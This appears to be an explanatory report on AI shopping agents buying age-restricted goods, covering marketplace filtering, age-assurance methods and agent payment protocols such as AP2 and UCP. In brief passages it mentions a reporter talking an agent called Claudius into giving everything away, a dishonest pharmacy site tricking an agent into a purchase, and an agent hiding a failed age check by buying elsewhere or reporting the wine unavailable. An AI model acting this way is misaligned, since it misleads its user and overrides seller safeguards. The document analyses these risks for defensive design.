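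Nobody seems to have published a count of alcohol, medicines or weapons that slipped into an AI assistant's catalogue. The closest evidence comes from ordinary online marketplaces, and it is discouraging. In September 2026 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published an evaluation of four second-hand marketplaces, which included a search for baby products that federal law effectively bans. Consumer Reports' *Banned, Unsafe Baby Products Still for Sale on Popular Secondhand Marketplaces* gives these counts for one of them, the infant in-bed sleeper:

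| Marketplace | Listings reviewed | Banned in-bed sleepers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Marketplace | 65 | 50 |
| Mercari | 400 | 12 |
| eBay | 400 | 7 |
| Craigslist | 49 | 2 |

The evaluators stopped counting sleepers on Facebook Marketplace at fifty. These figures are shares of the listings they looked at, so they don't show what proportion of banned products gets through. Calculating that would also require the number of listings each platform had blocked, which only the platforms could supply. Most of the sellers were private individuals, who are likely to be more careless than the approved merchants in an AI company's programme.

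The evaluators' own attempts to list products are more relevant to AI checkout. When they listed a used car seat on eBay, the form made them select "new", but they could still write in the description that the seat was used. A filter that read only the condition field would have classified the seat as new. None of the four platforms stopped them from listing a generator that resembled a recalled model, and none asked for the model number. Facebook Marketplace, Craigslist and Mercari removed none of the products that Consumer Reports reported, while eBay removed one within 30 minutes and left another up.

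According to Walsh's *It's time to finally stop unsafe products being sold online*, the British consumer group Which? found 40 products of serious concern on eight marketplaces in a few hours in October 2026. Which? has repeatedly reported unsafe products that disappeared and then returned. In an EU check of nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, 42% lacked required safety information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Those products were not necessarily unsafe, but the missing information suggests that filters based on what sellers enter may be unreliable.

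Sellers who want to get around a ban will also disguise what they sell. In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) note that human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of content and that fixed rules work poorly when wording changes. In their tests on dark-web pages, a language model was no better than older methods at separating illicit pages from lawful ones, but much better at sorting pages into 40 categories. Dark-web sellers have less reason to hide what they offer, so the same methods may do worse on an ordinary marketplace.

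### Kitchen knives, cooking wine and vitamins

Even an honest seller may not know whether a ban covers a product. Cooking wine usually contains far more than 0.5% alcohol, but producers add salt to make it unpleasant to drink, and many American grocers sell it without asking for ID. OpenAI bans "alcoholic beverages", which covers cooking wine only if it counts as a beverage. Vanilla extract, which must be at least 35% alcohol under US federal standards, raises the same question. Google's test is whether the sale requires an ID check, which is clearer, but only for a seller who knows the law where the customer lives.

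Whether a product is restricted can depend on where it is sold. Shops in England cannot legally sell kitchen knives to anyone under 18, while US federal law sets no such limit. OpenAI bans age-restricted weapons "where restricted by law", but the standard feed covers only the United States, ignores any other country a seller enters, and has no working field for individual states. New York bans shops from selling weight-loss and muscle-building supplements to under-18s, but most other states do not. OpenAI deals with such differences by applying a strict rule to everybody. It bans all supplements, and it bans pepper spray because many jurisdictions restrict it, although adults in every US state can lawfully carry some form of it.

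Automated filters tend to be too strict with borderline goods. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a model that screens requests to other AI systems, describes adding a new category of prohibited merchandise that included "wildlife and hunting tools". Given a request for help marketing a mousetrap that could also catch weasels, the model classed the request as prohibited merchandise, with a confidence of 0.67. A platform could send such uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but with millions of listings, even a small share would be a lot of work.

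### Browser agents never use the feed

A browser agent bypasses the feed, so the provider can only block certain sites or train the model to refuse. OpenAI did both with the browser agent it launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent "should not transact for regulated goods or gamble". In OpenAI's tests, it refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes ones, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% of high-stakes tasks for an earlier OpenAI agent. OpenAI gave no refusal rate for alcohol, medicines or weapons.

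The agent always asked the user to confirm before it completed a financial transaction, but in the wine example that user would be the 19-year-old. Blocking websites would not help much either, because OpenAI blocked sites associated with harmful or illicit activity, and an ordinary supermarket is not one of them.

So far, practical obstacles have probably prevented more of these purchases than rules on restricted goods have. In June 2026, Kahn reported that security protocols, missing standards and retailers' policies made it hard for agents to complete any purchase. That protection will weaken as more retailers open their checkouts to agents.

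### Is the ban worth its cost?

The best argument for a ban is that it needs no information about the buyer, so a platform does not have to collect identity documents, estimate ages or store records that thieves could steal. Users also cannot get past a ban with a persuasive story, as they might with an agent. Within the feed, the ban stops the 19-year-old's order whenever the platform correctly identifies the product as wine.

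A ban would burden lawful buyers. If one wine request in twenty came from somebody under 21, as in the earlier illustration, the ban would turn away 19 lawful buyers for every unlawful request it stopped. Most of them would lose little, because they could buy the wine on the shop's own website. People who rely on an assistant because they cannot easily use a website, such as some blind customers, would lose more.

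A ban might also push buyers towards agents with fewer rules, though nobody seems to have measured this. For example, a teenager whom ChatGPT refuses can open a browser agent on a parent's computer instead. Leaving a restricted agent is not always harmful, because when an adult goes straight to a wine shop's checkout, the seller can carry out its usual checks.

Alcohol sellers and pharmacies have said little publicly about the ban itself. Firms that serve the drinks trade seem to see it as temporary, and some have a product to sell when it ends. The company Drinks, for example, began as an online wine seller and in 2015 moved into compliance and sales systems for the whole industry, according to PYMNTS's *Conversational AI Stirs Up Spirit Sector’s Digital Transformation*. Vinetur's *How Walmart and OpenAI could reshape alcohol sales through AI* argues that selling alcohol at scale requires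 automated compliance. Brannon expects AI companies to allow more alcohol sales in time and advises sellers to prepare by marking every restricted product in their data.

Consumer groups want platforms to do more before a product goes on sale. Oriene Shin of Consumer Reports said parents "should not have to be product safety experts". Which? wants new legislation because it believes marketplaces will not improve unless the law forces them to. Neither group was discussing AI checkout, but their findings are a good reason not to judge a ban by its wording. Consumer Reports considered some of the marketplaces' written policies strong, but gave all four companies its lowest rating for catching banned products before sale.

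Banning easily recognised goods, such as spirits and handguns, is a reasonable default while an assistant cannot reliably verify a buyer's age or licence. A ban on vitamins is much harder to justify. For wine, Google's policy of blocking checkout but allowing cart transfer looks better than OpenAI's complete exclusion, because an adult can still choose a bottle with the assistant and finish the order with the seller. The seller must then check whether the buyer is old enough.

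## Proving a buyer's age online

Methods of checking a buyer's age online, known as age assurance, range from a tick-box to a signed statement on the buyer's phone. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the buyer supplies | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A tick or a typed date of birth | What the customer claims |
| Payment-card check | A card | That the card works, or that the bank's records show an adult cardholder |
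| Database matching | Name, address and date of birth | That an adult with those details exists |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | Roughly how old the buyer looks |
| Document scan with a face match | Photographs of an identity document, and a selfie | The date of birth on the document, and that the faces match |
| Proof-of-age credential | A signed statement from a phone | That a trusted issuer found the holder to be over a given age |

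Each method ends with a yes or no on whether the buyer is old enough. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026), a review of 85 publications on age checks for children, points out that a typed date of birth and a government ID can produce an identical claim. This becomes a problem when one company passes the answer to another. If an agent tells a wine shop that its user is over 21, the shop can't tell whether the agent's provider checked a passport or only had the user tick a box.

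### Typed dates, cards and records

Self-declaration gives the seller only the customer's word, which, as the wine example showed, an agent can supply without asking anyone.

Credit cards are rough evidence of age, because banks in some countries give them only to adults. In the UK nobody under 18 can have a credit card of their own, though many children have debit cards. Credit cards are less useful as evidence in the United States, where people can get one at 18 but cannot legally buy wine until 21.

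*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested card checks and other age checks on 154 popular adult websites, visited from Italy, Germany, France and the UK. Fifteen companies ran the sites' age checks, and five of them offered a card check. A made-up card number failed every time because the sites put through a real transaction. The researchers didn't try a real card belonging to somebody else, which a teenager at home would be most likely to use.

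The card industry has designed a more precise check, in which the seller asks the bank about the cardholder's age. It builds on 3-D Secure, the system that sometimes sends shoppers to their bank's app to approve an online payment. The *Attribute Verification Message Extension* from EMVCo, which writes the card networks' technical standards, describes the exchange. Along with the usual payment details, the seller sends the attribute "age", a comparison such as "at least", and a number such as 18, or presumably 21 for a US wine shop. The bank checks its own records and, without disclosing the date of birth, returns a code for yes, no, unable to check, or not supported. The reply can also include the method the bank used.

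Banks don't have to support the extension, so a seller needs another method for customers whose bank doesn't answer. The extension would suit an agent that reorders wine every month, because the bank may answer without contacting the cardholder and the seller can start a request while the customer is away from the checkout. The more serious difficulty with agents is that the answer describes the cardholder, who may not be the person ordering. If the 19-year-old's order goes on the parent's card, the bank will correctly report that the cardholder is over 21.

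Database matching compares the customer's details with records that another organisation holds. A checking company may infer that a customer is an adult without knowing their date of birth. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* gives electoral enrolment and transaction history as examples of useful records. The Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, ran a large trial for the Australian government in 2025.

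This method needs no camera or document, but it shows only that an adult with those details exists. Most teenagers know their parents' names, address and birthdays, and a household's agent probably has them stored. Matching may also fail to verify adults with few official records, such as recent immigrants. Weaker signals did badly on the adult sites. Three providers tried to judge age from an email account, and none accepted the researchers' own genuine accounts. The only provider that used phone numbers accepted a number not linked to any particular adult.

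### Estimating age from a face

In facial age estimation, the buyer looks into a camera, and software trained on the faces of people whose ages are known estimates the buyer's age. The buyer doesn't have to give a name or show a document. Because the estimates are often wrong by several years, sellers usually require an estimated age above the legal minimum, just as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Buyers whose estimated age is too low have to prove their age another way.

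The US standards institute NIST tests this software regularly. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran it on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The edition updated in August 2025 covers 33 algorithms. For each one, the researchers measured how many people of each age the software wrongly estimated as 25 or over. On the immigration-office photographs, the algorithms with the lowest, middle and highest error rates for 17-year-olds did as follows:

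| Algorithm | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 (lowest) | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Ondato-001 (middle) | 7.8% | 10.7% | 16.9% | 24.8% |
| Hzailu-001 (highest) | 52.2% | 59.0% | 66.3% | 71.7% |

If a US wine shop accepted everyone the software estimated to be 25 or older, Idemia's algorithm would pass about one 19-year-old in eighteen, and Ondato's one in six. Raising the threshold to 28 would cut those rates to 1.8% and 4.3%, but more people in their twenties would need other proof of age.

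The best age-estimation algorithms have improved since NIST's first round of tests in 2024, when Biometric Update reported error rates from 4.7% to 35.3%. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, from the German firm Dermalog. These rates appear to be for 17-year-olds. If so, most of the gain came before August 2025, because the drop since then, from 1.9% to 1.7%, is well within that margin.

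Error rates also vary with sex and place of birth. With the age threshold set at 25, the Ondato algorithm wrongly passed 1.4% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.1% of girls. Among 17-year-old boys, it passed 0.6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 9% of those born in West Africa. The photographs came from official archives, and most algorithms did worse on border webcam pictures than on office portraits, so selfies taken in poor light may well produce more errors than the table shows.

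The Australian trial produced worse results. It covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government, which concluded that age assurance is practical. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) covers the 13 vendors that estimated age and more than 27,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. When the minimum age was 16, six systems together passed 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. They also refused 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds, although the accompanying text gives lower figures (8.5% and 2.6%). The testers left out two providers that consistently did badly at this limit.

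Those systems had to decide at 16 without a safety margin, which the trial recommended adding. The trial found that for a limit of 18, wrong passes approached zero once a seller accepted only estimates of 21 or 22 and above. That looks optimistic, because the average error for 17-year-olds in the same tests was 2.4 years, so errors of four years can't be very rare. In NIST's tests, Idemia's algorithm estimated that 1.9% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over.

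Lavermicocca and colleagues tested whether people could deliberately fool the software, which NIST did not. They tried prepared images and video on the ten providers that estimated age from selfies, allowing three attempts for each approach, and got past every provider at least once. Half failed against the simplest approach. The error rates therefore understate the problem posed by determined teenagers.

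### What happens to 10,000 young buyers

Suppose a shop in the UK, where the minimum age for buying alcohol is 18, accepts anyone the software estimates to be 25 or over. Of its 10,000 youngest customers, 1,000 are 17, and there are 3,000 each aged 18, 19 and 20. With Ondato's algorithm, 78 of the 17-year-olds (7.8%) pass. The pass rates at 18, 19 and 20 are 10.7%, 16.9% and 24.8%, so 1,572 of the 9,000 adults pass and the other 7,428 have to prove their age another way.

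| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults who pass at once | Adults who need a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 19 | 567 | 8,433 |
| Ondato-001 | 78 | 1,572 | 7,428 |
| Hzailu-001 | 522 | 5,910 | 3,090 |

If the shop has no second check, it refuses the number of adults shown in the last column. The algorithm that lets the fewest 17-year-olds through also inconveniences the most adults. The burden would be much smaller across all the shop's customers, since few 40-year-olds look under 25. In the United States, all 10,000 customers would be too young to buy alcohol, and at the same setting Idemia's algorithm would pass 586 of them and Ondato's would pass 1,650.

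Facial estimation is useful for excusing older customers from further checks, but it can't establish whether a customer near the age limit is old enough. The draft international standard used in the Australian trial also advises against estimation where the law requires an exact age. A wine seller that uses facial estimation needs a stronger check for everyone whose estimated age falls below the threshold.

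### Scanning a document

The usual stronger check uses a passport or driving licence. The buyer photographs the document and takes a selfie. Software then reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the portrait. Some apps also read the chip in a passport or identity card. The chip is harder to fake than a photograph because the issuing government has digitally signed its data, and any alteration breaks the signature.

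In practice, many checks are much less thorough. Eight of the 15 providers on the adult sites accepted identity documents as proof of age, and four of those eight approved documents that the researchers had made to look fake. Only two of the eight also required a selfie to match the portrait, and neither accepted the fakes. The forgeries were crude, so the other four providers might still approve better ones. Adult sites also have more reason than a wine merchant to keep checks quick, because their visitors dislike identifying themselves. The UK, France, Germany and Italy all required age checks, but only 69 of the 154 sites had one for visitors from the UK, 38 for France, seven for Germany and four for Italy.

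A document scan gives whoever runs it more than the buyer's age. A driving licence, for example, usually also shows a name, an address and a licence number, but an online wine shop needs only the age from it.

### A credential that shows only "over 18"

A proof-of-age credential solves that problem by separating the identity check from the purchase. The European Union's version appears in ageverification.dev's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications*, which comes with a sample app that countries and companies can adapt. The EU intended the app to fill the gap until its Digital Identity Wallets arrive, which it planned for the end of 2026. The specification involves an issuer, an app on the buyer's phone, and a seller or website, which engineers call the relying party. It works like this:

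1. The buyer installs the app and asks an issuer, such as a bank, a mobile operator or a government register, for proof of age.
2. The issuer establishes the buyer's age from a national electronic ID, its existing customer checks, or a passport or identity card.
3. The issuer signs a batch of proofs, ideally 30, and sends them to the phone. Each contains the statement that the holder is over 18, but no name or date of birth, and should expire within three months. After that the buyer has to go through the identity check again.
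4. At checkout, the seller's website asks for proof. If the buyer is shopping on the phone, the app opens. On a computer, the buyer scans a QR code with the phone.
5. The app checks that its owner is present, by PIN, fingerprint or face, for example, and shows the request. When the buyer confirms, the app sends one proof and deletes it from the batch.
6. The seller verifies the signature and the expiry date, and checks that the issuer is on a list kept by the European Commission.

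Every proof carries a unique signature, so two shops that received the same proof could work out that they had the same customer. Issuing proofs in batches prevents this by letting the buyer use each one only once. However, an issuer that kept copies could recognise a proof that a shop showed it, and would then know where its customer had been shopping.

Zero-knowledge proof closes that gap. Instead of the signed proof, the app sends the result of a calculation that it could complete only if it had a valid one. ageverification.dev's *Age Verification Profile* requires the calculation to show that a real issuer signed the proof, that the proof is for "over 18", that it hasn't expired, and that the app has the matching secret key. The seller can check all this without seeing the proof or its signature, so it has nothing that the issuer could recognise, though the seller still learns which issuer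 signed. Support for zero-knowledge proof is a recommendation, and an app can use the ordinary method if a seller can't handle it. Zero-knowledge proof makes the check more private, but it doesn't make the age more reliable.

Several US states issue mobile driving licences, which are official licences held on a phone and use the same international data format. A seller can request a single fact from one, such as whether the holder is over 21, without receiving the name or address. The over-21 check matters to American alcohol sellers because the European app has to support only "over 18", although issuers may add other ages.

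A credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. The EU's sample app can read a passport, but each country or company that adapts the app has to add the check that the passport is genuine, and matching the holder's face is optional. Without a face match, a teenager could enrol with a parent's passport, and every later proof would appear valid. The European specification also provides no way to cancel a proof early, so the proofs on a stolen phone remain valid until they expire, though the thief would still have to unlock the app.

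The sites in the June 2026 study did not use credentials either, and none offered a check based on a national digital ID. The European designers prioritized access to websites over sales of alcohol and tobacco, but an app provider may support both.

### Who is present when an agent shows the proof

Bank and database checks verify the age of someone who may not be present for the purchase. Selfies can require a person to be present, and so can credentials, depending on where the agent keeps them.

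Suppose the parent in the wine example could give the agent a copy of a mobile driving licence to present whenever a seller asked. When the 19-year-old asks for a bottle, every check succeeds, even if the parent is asleep, because the signature is genuine and the licence holder is over 21. Used this way, the licence is little better than the date of birth the grocer already has on file, and it could be worse, because the seller has good reason to trust it.

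The European rules prevent this arrangement. The app must authenticate its user every time it shows a proof. The current version rules out storing proofs with remote services, and issuers may send them only to apps on the Commission's list. An agent provider could build an app that qualified for the list, but that app would also have to authenticate its user each time. The profile leaves "device bound" proofs, which would tie a proof to one phone, for a possible later version.

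It is safer for the agent to fill the basket and then stop. The seller's request for proof of age goes to the holder's phone, where the holder unlocks the app, reads the request and confirms. A 19-year-old could then get wine using a parent's app only if the parent took part or the 19-year-old unlocked the app. An agent couldn't complete a monthly wine order overnight unless someone responded, but unlocking a phone once a month is a small burden for a product that the law restricts.

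Where the agent runs also matters. The European specification says that if the shopping happens on one device and the age-verification app is on another, the two should be close together, to protect against certain attacks. A browser agent on the user's laptop can meet that condition, but an agent on its provider's servers can't, because the QR code would appear in a data centre and the agent would have to forward it to a phone elsewhere. To the seller, that would look much like a stranger passing the code to an adult who had agreed to help.

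Unlocking the app doesn't fully establish who wants the wine. The app may accept a PIN, which a teenager in the same house may well know, and the specification, by its own account, can't deal with every risk of a shared phone. A parent may also approve the request without thinking, as people in Yan's experiment often did with an agent's unrequested actions. The proof also doesn't identify the order it was for, so signed purchase authority has to provide that link.

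Sellers can also undo much of this protection by remembering the result. The specification lets a seller record in a customer's account that they have proved their age, so that later purchases need no new proof. A browser agent working from a parent's logged-in account could then order wine for anyone in the house. ageverification.dev recommends a secure login for such accounts and warns about shared devices, but the adult sites show how loosely sellers may apply this advice. Eleven of 26 sites that didn't require an account accepted a visitor's earlier check for between 100 days and a year, and 13 of 15 sites with accounts let two devices on different networks use the same account at once. An alcohol seller would do better to ask for fresh proof with every order, since it often can't tell whether an agent is placing it.

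### What age checks cost in privacy

The most common objection is that age checks create collections of faces and identity documents that criminals want to steal. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite the 2024 compromise of an age-verification company and a 2025 breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord, which exposed images of government IDs. Providers reply that they delete images quickly or never receive them. In the Australian trial, most of the companies that estimated age kept no images, and two did the whole calculation on the user's device.

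Such promises are hard for outsiders to check. According to Biometric Update, the trial preliminarily found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Those tools would require them to keep records that a privacy-minded provider deletes.

People also object to a check that connects their name to what they buy or watch. The usual reply is "double anonymity", in which the website doesn't learn who the visitor is and the checking company doesn't learn which website they want to use. Among adult sites with age checks, 40 of 69 offered this to British visitors and 29 of 38 to French visitors. Lavermicocca and colleagues note that users cannot practically verify it, but still favour separating the identity check from access to the site, provided auditors can inspect the data passing between the two. A stolen database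 would then hold names or browsing habits, but not both.

A credential with a zero-knowledge proof lets a customer buy wine online without the shop holding a copy of their driving licence or the credential's issuer, perhaps their bank, learning about the purchase. These are better reasons to use one than anonymity, because the seller still needs a name and address to deliver the bottle.

Digital rights groups have questioned whether official claims for the technology are honest. John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the Australian trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about its preliminary report. His organisation said that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's favourable claims. The criticism is fair on accuracy near the age limit, since a system that passes 73% of 15-year-olds as 16 does little to enforce a limit of 16. The trial's defenders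 can answer that it openly recommended a safety margin and a second check, which the 73% figure does not include.

Age checks also shut out some adults, including people without a smartphone or a current identity document. The European specification provides for in-person enrolment and other alternatives, but leaves it to each country and company to offer them. Of the 85 publications Ma and colleagues reviewed, 46 raised privacy and data protection, but only 25 raised accuracy, error or fairness. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded a child, or how the child could appeal.

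When an age check wrongly refuses an adult, an AI agent could make the mistake harder to notice. A 22-year-old shopping without an agent sees the refusal and can look for a passport. If an agent receives the refusal and buys from another shop, or reports that the wine was unavailable, the customer never learns that the check made a mistake. The agent should tell the customer that the age check failed and which other proof the seller will accept.

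## Proving what the user authorised

A proof-of-age credential shows that an adult unlocked a phone, but not which order that adult meant to approve. Mandates record what the user allowed an agent to buy and how much it could spend. The best-documented mandate system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced it in September 2025, and work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

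When an agent places an order, the seller can't tell whether the user wanted the goods or the agent made a mistake. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore treats the agent as a potential attacker. The agent may search and choose freely, but it has to show signed permission before anyone accepts its payment.

### Two mandates and five roles

AP2 divides the user's permission into two documents. The checkout mandate goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how much the agent may spend, whom it may pay and which card it may use. The seller signs the final basket, and both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from that signed basket. If anyone changes the basket afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the mandates.

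| Role | Who might play it | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The user's AI assistant | Draft the mandates, fill the basket and present the mandates to the others |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen in the assistant's app, or a bank's wallet app | Show the terms to the user and obtain approval |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet | Check that the payment is within the limits of the payment mandate, then release a payment token |
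| Merchant | The grocer | Check that the basket is the one it signed and meets the conditions in the checkout mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | The grocer's payment company | Check that the payment token belongs to this basket |

One company may play several of these roles. The trusted surface must not be a language model, and all the checks must run as ordinary code with fixed rules. This is an improvement on an agent that enforces its own limits, because the reporter who talked Claudius into giving everything away could not have done the same with a program that compares a basket with a list.

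Mandates are either closed or open. A closed mandate covers one finished basket, and a user who is present approves it directly. A user who will be absent approves open mandates beforehand. These contain conditions instead of a basket, and the agent later adds closed mandates that must meet those conditions.

A mandate may carry the agent provider's signature instead of the user's. In one arrangement that AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes, a bank or other issuer puts a credential in the user's wallet, and the wallet signs once the user has approved. In another, the agent provider signs with its own key after showing the user the terms. A mandate signed this way is the provider's assurance that the user agreed, and each seller has to decide which providers to trust.

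### A purchase while the user is away

Suppose the parent in the wine example tells an assistant to order "red wine, under $40" and then goes to work. OpenAI and Google keep alcohol out of their own checkouts, so this has to be some other assistant, working with a grocer that has agreed to sell wine this way. The order would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The assistant repeats back what it thinks the parent wants and turns it into conditions. The $40 becomes a maximum payment. "Red wine" is harder, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions, a list of permitted sellers and a list of permitted items by product number. The assistant therefore looks up, say, twelve bottles that the grocer stocks and lists them.
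2. The trusted surface shows these conditions, and the parent approves them with a fingerprint. The wallet or the agent provider signs both open mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as is practical. In AP2's own example they last an hour.
3. With the parent gone, the assistant puts one of the twelve bottles in a basket. The grocer signs the basket and asks for a mandate.
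4. The assistant writes closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the total against the limit and issues a payment token.
6. It sends the token and the checkout mandates to the grocer. The grocer confirms that the basket hasn't changed and that the bottle is on the list, then starts the payment.
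7. The payment processor checks that the token matches the basket. It and the grocer both send back signed receipts.

AP2 requires the assistant to reveal no more of the open mandate than the purchase needs, so it must not show the grocer all twelve bottles when buying one. It also must not use the mandates for a second basket unless it gets a receipt rejecting the first. Enforcing that rule is largely left to the assistant's software, although the credential provider may also refuse duplicates.

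Translating a request into conditions changes it slightly. The limit applies to the whole payment, so a $36 bottle with $6 delivery would fail, which may not be what the parent meant. Translation can also help by making a permission more specific. AP2 has no condition for "groceries", the word in the parent's earlier $100-a-week permission, so the assistant would have to list the permitted items, and it could buy wine only if somebody approved a list that included it. People do approve long lists without reading them, but the list would at least name the wine.

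None of this is routine yet. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts fully delegated purchases "in the near future", and its sample agents use mock payment companies. The documents are also rough in places. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A bank and an assistant that interpret that field differently could disagree about a limit by a factor of 100.

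### The same order from the 19-year-old

Suppose the 19-year-old installs the assistant on their own phone, adds their own debit card and asks for red wine under $40. The face scan succeeds because the phone is theirs. The wallet signs the open mandates, the assistant signs the closed ones, and the credential provider confirms that the $25 price is within the $40 limit. The grocer confirms that it signed the basket and that the bottle is on the list. Every signature verifies and nobody has lied or borrowed anything, but the sale is illegal in every US state because the buyer is under 21.

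AP2's published conditions don't include age. The payment conditions cover the amount, a total budget, the payee, the card, the payment service, the dates, how often the agent may repeat the payment, and the link to the checkout mandate. The bank probably knows the customer's date of birth but doesn't see the basket, while the grocer sees the basket but doesn't know the date of birth. Dividing the permission in two is good for privacy, but it means neither party has both of the legally relevant facts.

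If the family account's approval screen accepts a PIN that the 19-year-old knows, the 19-year-old can approve a named bottle and the mandate will record that the parent approved it at that time. The grocer would then have a false record that looks like stronger evidence of the parent's order than a logged-in account ever provided.

With a standing order, purchases can happen long after the user approved them. A payment mandate can allow a payment every month, up to twelve times, so one fingerprint could cover a year's payments. AP2 doesn't yet support using one open checkout mandate for several orders, so it's not clear how a monthly wine order would work in full.

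A mandate also doesn't record why the agent made its choice. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready online shops are for agents, points out that these protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it. If a dishonest pharmacy's website tricks an agent into buying an antibiotic, the mandate will show an ordinary, properly approved purchase.

### How a seller can stop the agent

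Liquor law binds the seller, so the seller needs a way to interrupt a purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the set of messages behind buying in Google's AI Mode and Gemini, provides one. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the seller gives each checkout a status. An `incomplete` checkout still lacks something, such as a valid phone number, which the assistant can often fix by itself. A `ready_for_complete` checkout needs nothing more. The useful status for restricted goods is `requires_escalation`, which means the seller needs the buyer to take part. The seller must include a link with this status, and the assistant must send the buyer to it.

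A seller may escalate to the buyer because it needs information that its interface can't accept, such as a choice of delivery slot. It may also escalate a finished basket because policy or regulation requires the buyer's authorisation first. The specification's example of this second case is an order over $500. A wine shop could use either kind of escalation to bring the buyer to its own ID check.

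This link is probably the most valuable part of UCP for restricted goods, but it has weaknesses. It reaches whoever is using the assistant, who may be the 19-year-old, so the page it opens still needs a proper age check. A browser agent could also open that page and carry on clicking, since it is an ordinary web page. UCP requires agents to hand over to a trusted screen with fixed behaviour, but the seller can't easily see whether one did. Checkouts also expire after six hours unless the seller chooses otherwise, so a basket that an agent fills at 1 a.m. may have expired by breakfast.

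For sellers who use both protocols, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds a second safeguard. Once the assistant and the seller have both declared support for it, mandates are compulsory and the seller must refuse any order that arrives without one. If the seller can't confirm that a basket meets the conditions in an open mandate, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error and bring the user back to approve the basket in person. Without the extension, UCP requires a person to finish every order on a trusted screen.

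UCP also has rules for statements about the buyer, intended mainly for discounts. An assistant can tell the seller that its user is a student or belongs to a loyalty scheme. The specification calls these "claims, not verified facts", because the seller has only the assistant's word for them, and it warns that relying on them could lead to wrong prices or give people restricted products they shouldn't have. The seller may act on a claim provisionally, but it must not complete the sale until somebody proves the claim or the assistant withdraws it.

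In the specification's example, an assistant claims that its user is a student. The seller provisionally takes 10% off and sends a link to a verification page. The checkout stays incomplete until the user proves their status, or until the assistant drops the claim and the seller removes the discount.

Age fits this pattern badly. A student who drops the claim pays full price, but if a buyer drops the claim to be over 21, the checkout would have no unresolved claims and the rule on claims would no longer block the wine sale. The rule also doesn't help if the assistant never mentions age. The seller therefore has to require proof of age, through a verification step like the student's or a hand-off, without waiting for the agent to raise the subject.

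Some financial rules require warnings, and UCP lets a seller mark these as disclosures. The assistant must then show the warning beside the product and may not hide or collapse it. An assistant that can't do this must send the buyer to the seller's site. If the buyer also has to acknowledge the warning, the seller can combine the disclosure with a hand-off.

### What the other schemes identify

Several other schemes are meant to make agents' purchases trustworthy, and they differ in what they identify. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, identifies the agent. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a list of registered keys. A shop that blocks bots can then let in the shopping agents it wants. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

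Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, mainly deals with the user's instruction to the agent. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on settling agents' purchases, works through an example. One credential ties the user to a cryptographic key, and another limits the agent to a list of approved shops and a ceiling of $60. At checkout the agent adds its own final credentials. It buys a charger for $45 from an approved shop, and the whole chain verifies. *RAILS* notes that the chain answered whether the agent could pay. The same checks would pass for a 19-year-old's wine order, because they don't establish whether the buyer is old enough.

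Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary. AP2 sets out who may do what, for whom and within what limits, while Verifiable Intent turns the user's approval into evidence that others can check without relying on one company's logs. Kaushik's description includes "identity binding", which means linking the user to a key, often one protected by the user's device. This doesn't by itself give a wine shop the buyer's name or date of birth.

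The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would draw on both to develop common standards. One working group, with chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, deals with how agents authenticate themselves and act for users. Another, with chairs from Visa and Mastercard, deals with payments. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says that the group will evaluate the two contributions and develop them further, so the eventual standard may differ from AP2 version 0.2. This work would be a sensible place to add a standard age condition, since the card networks and several large agent providers are already involved.

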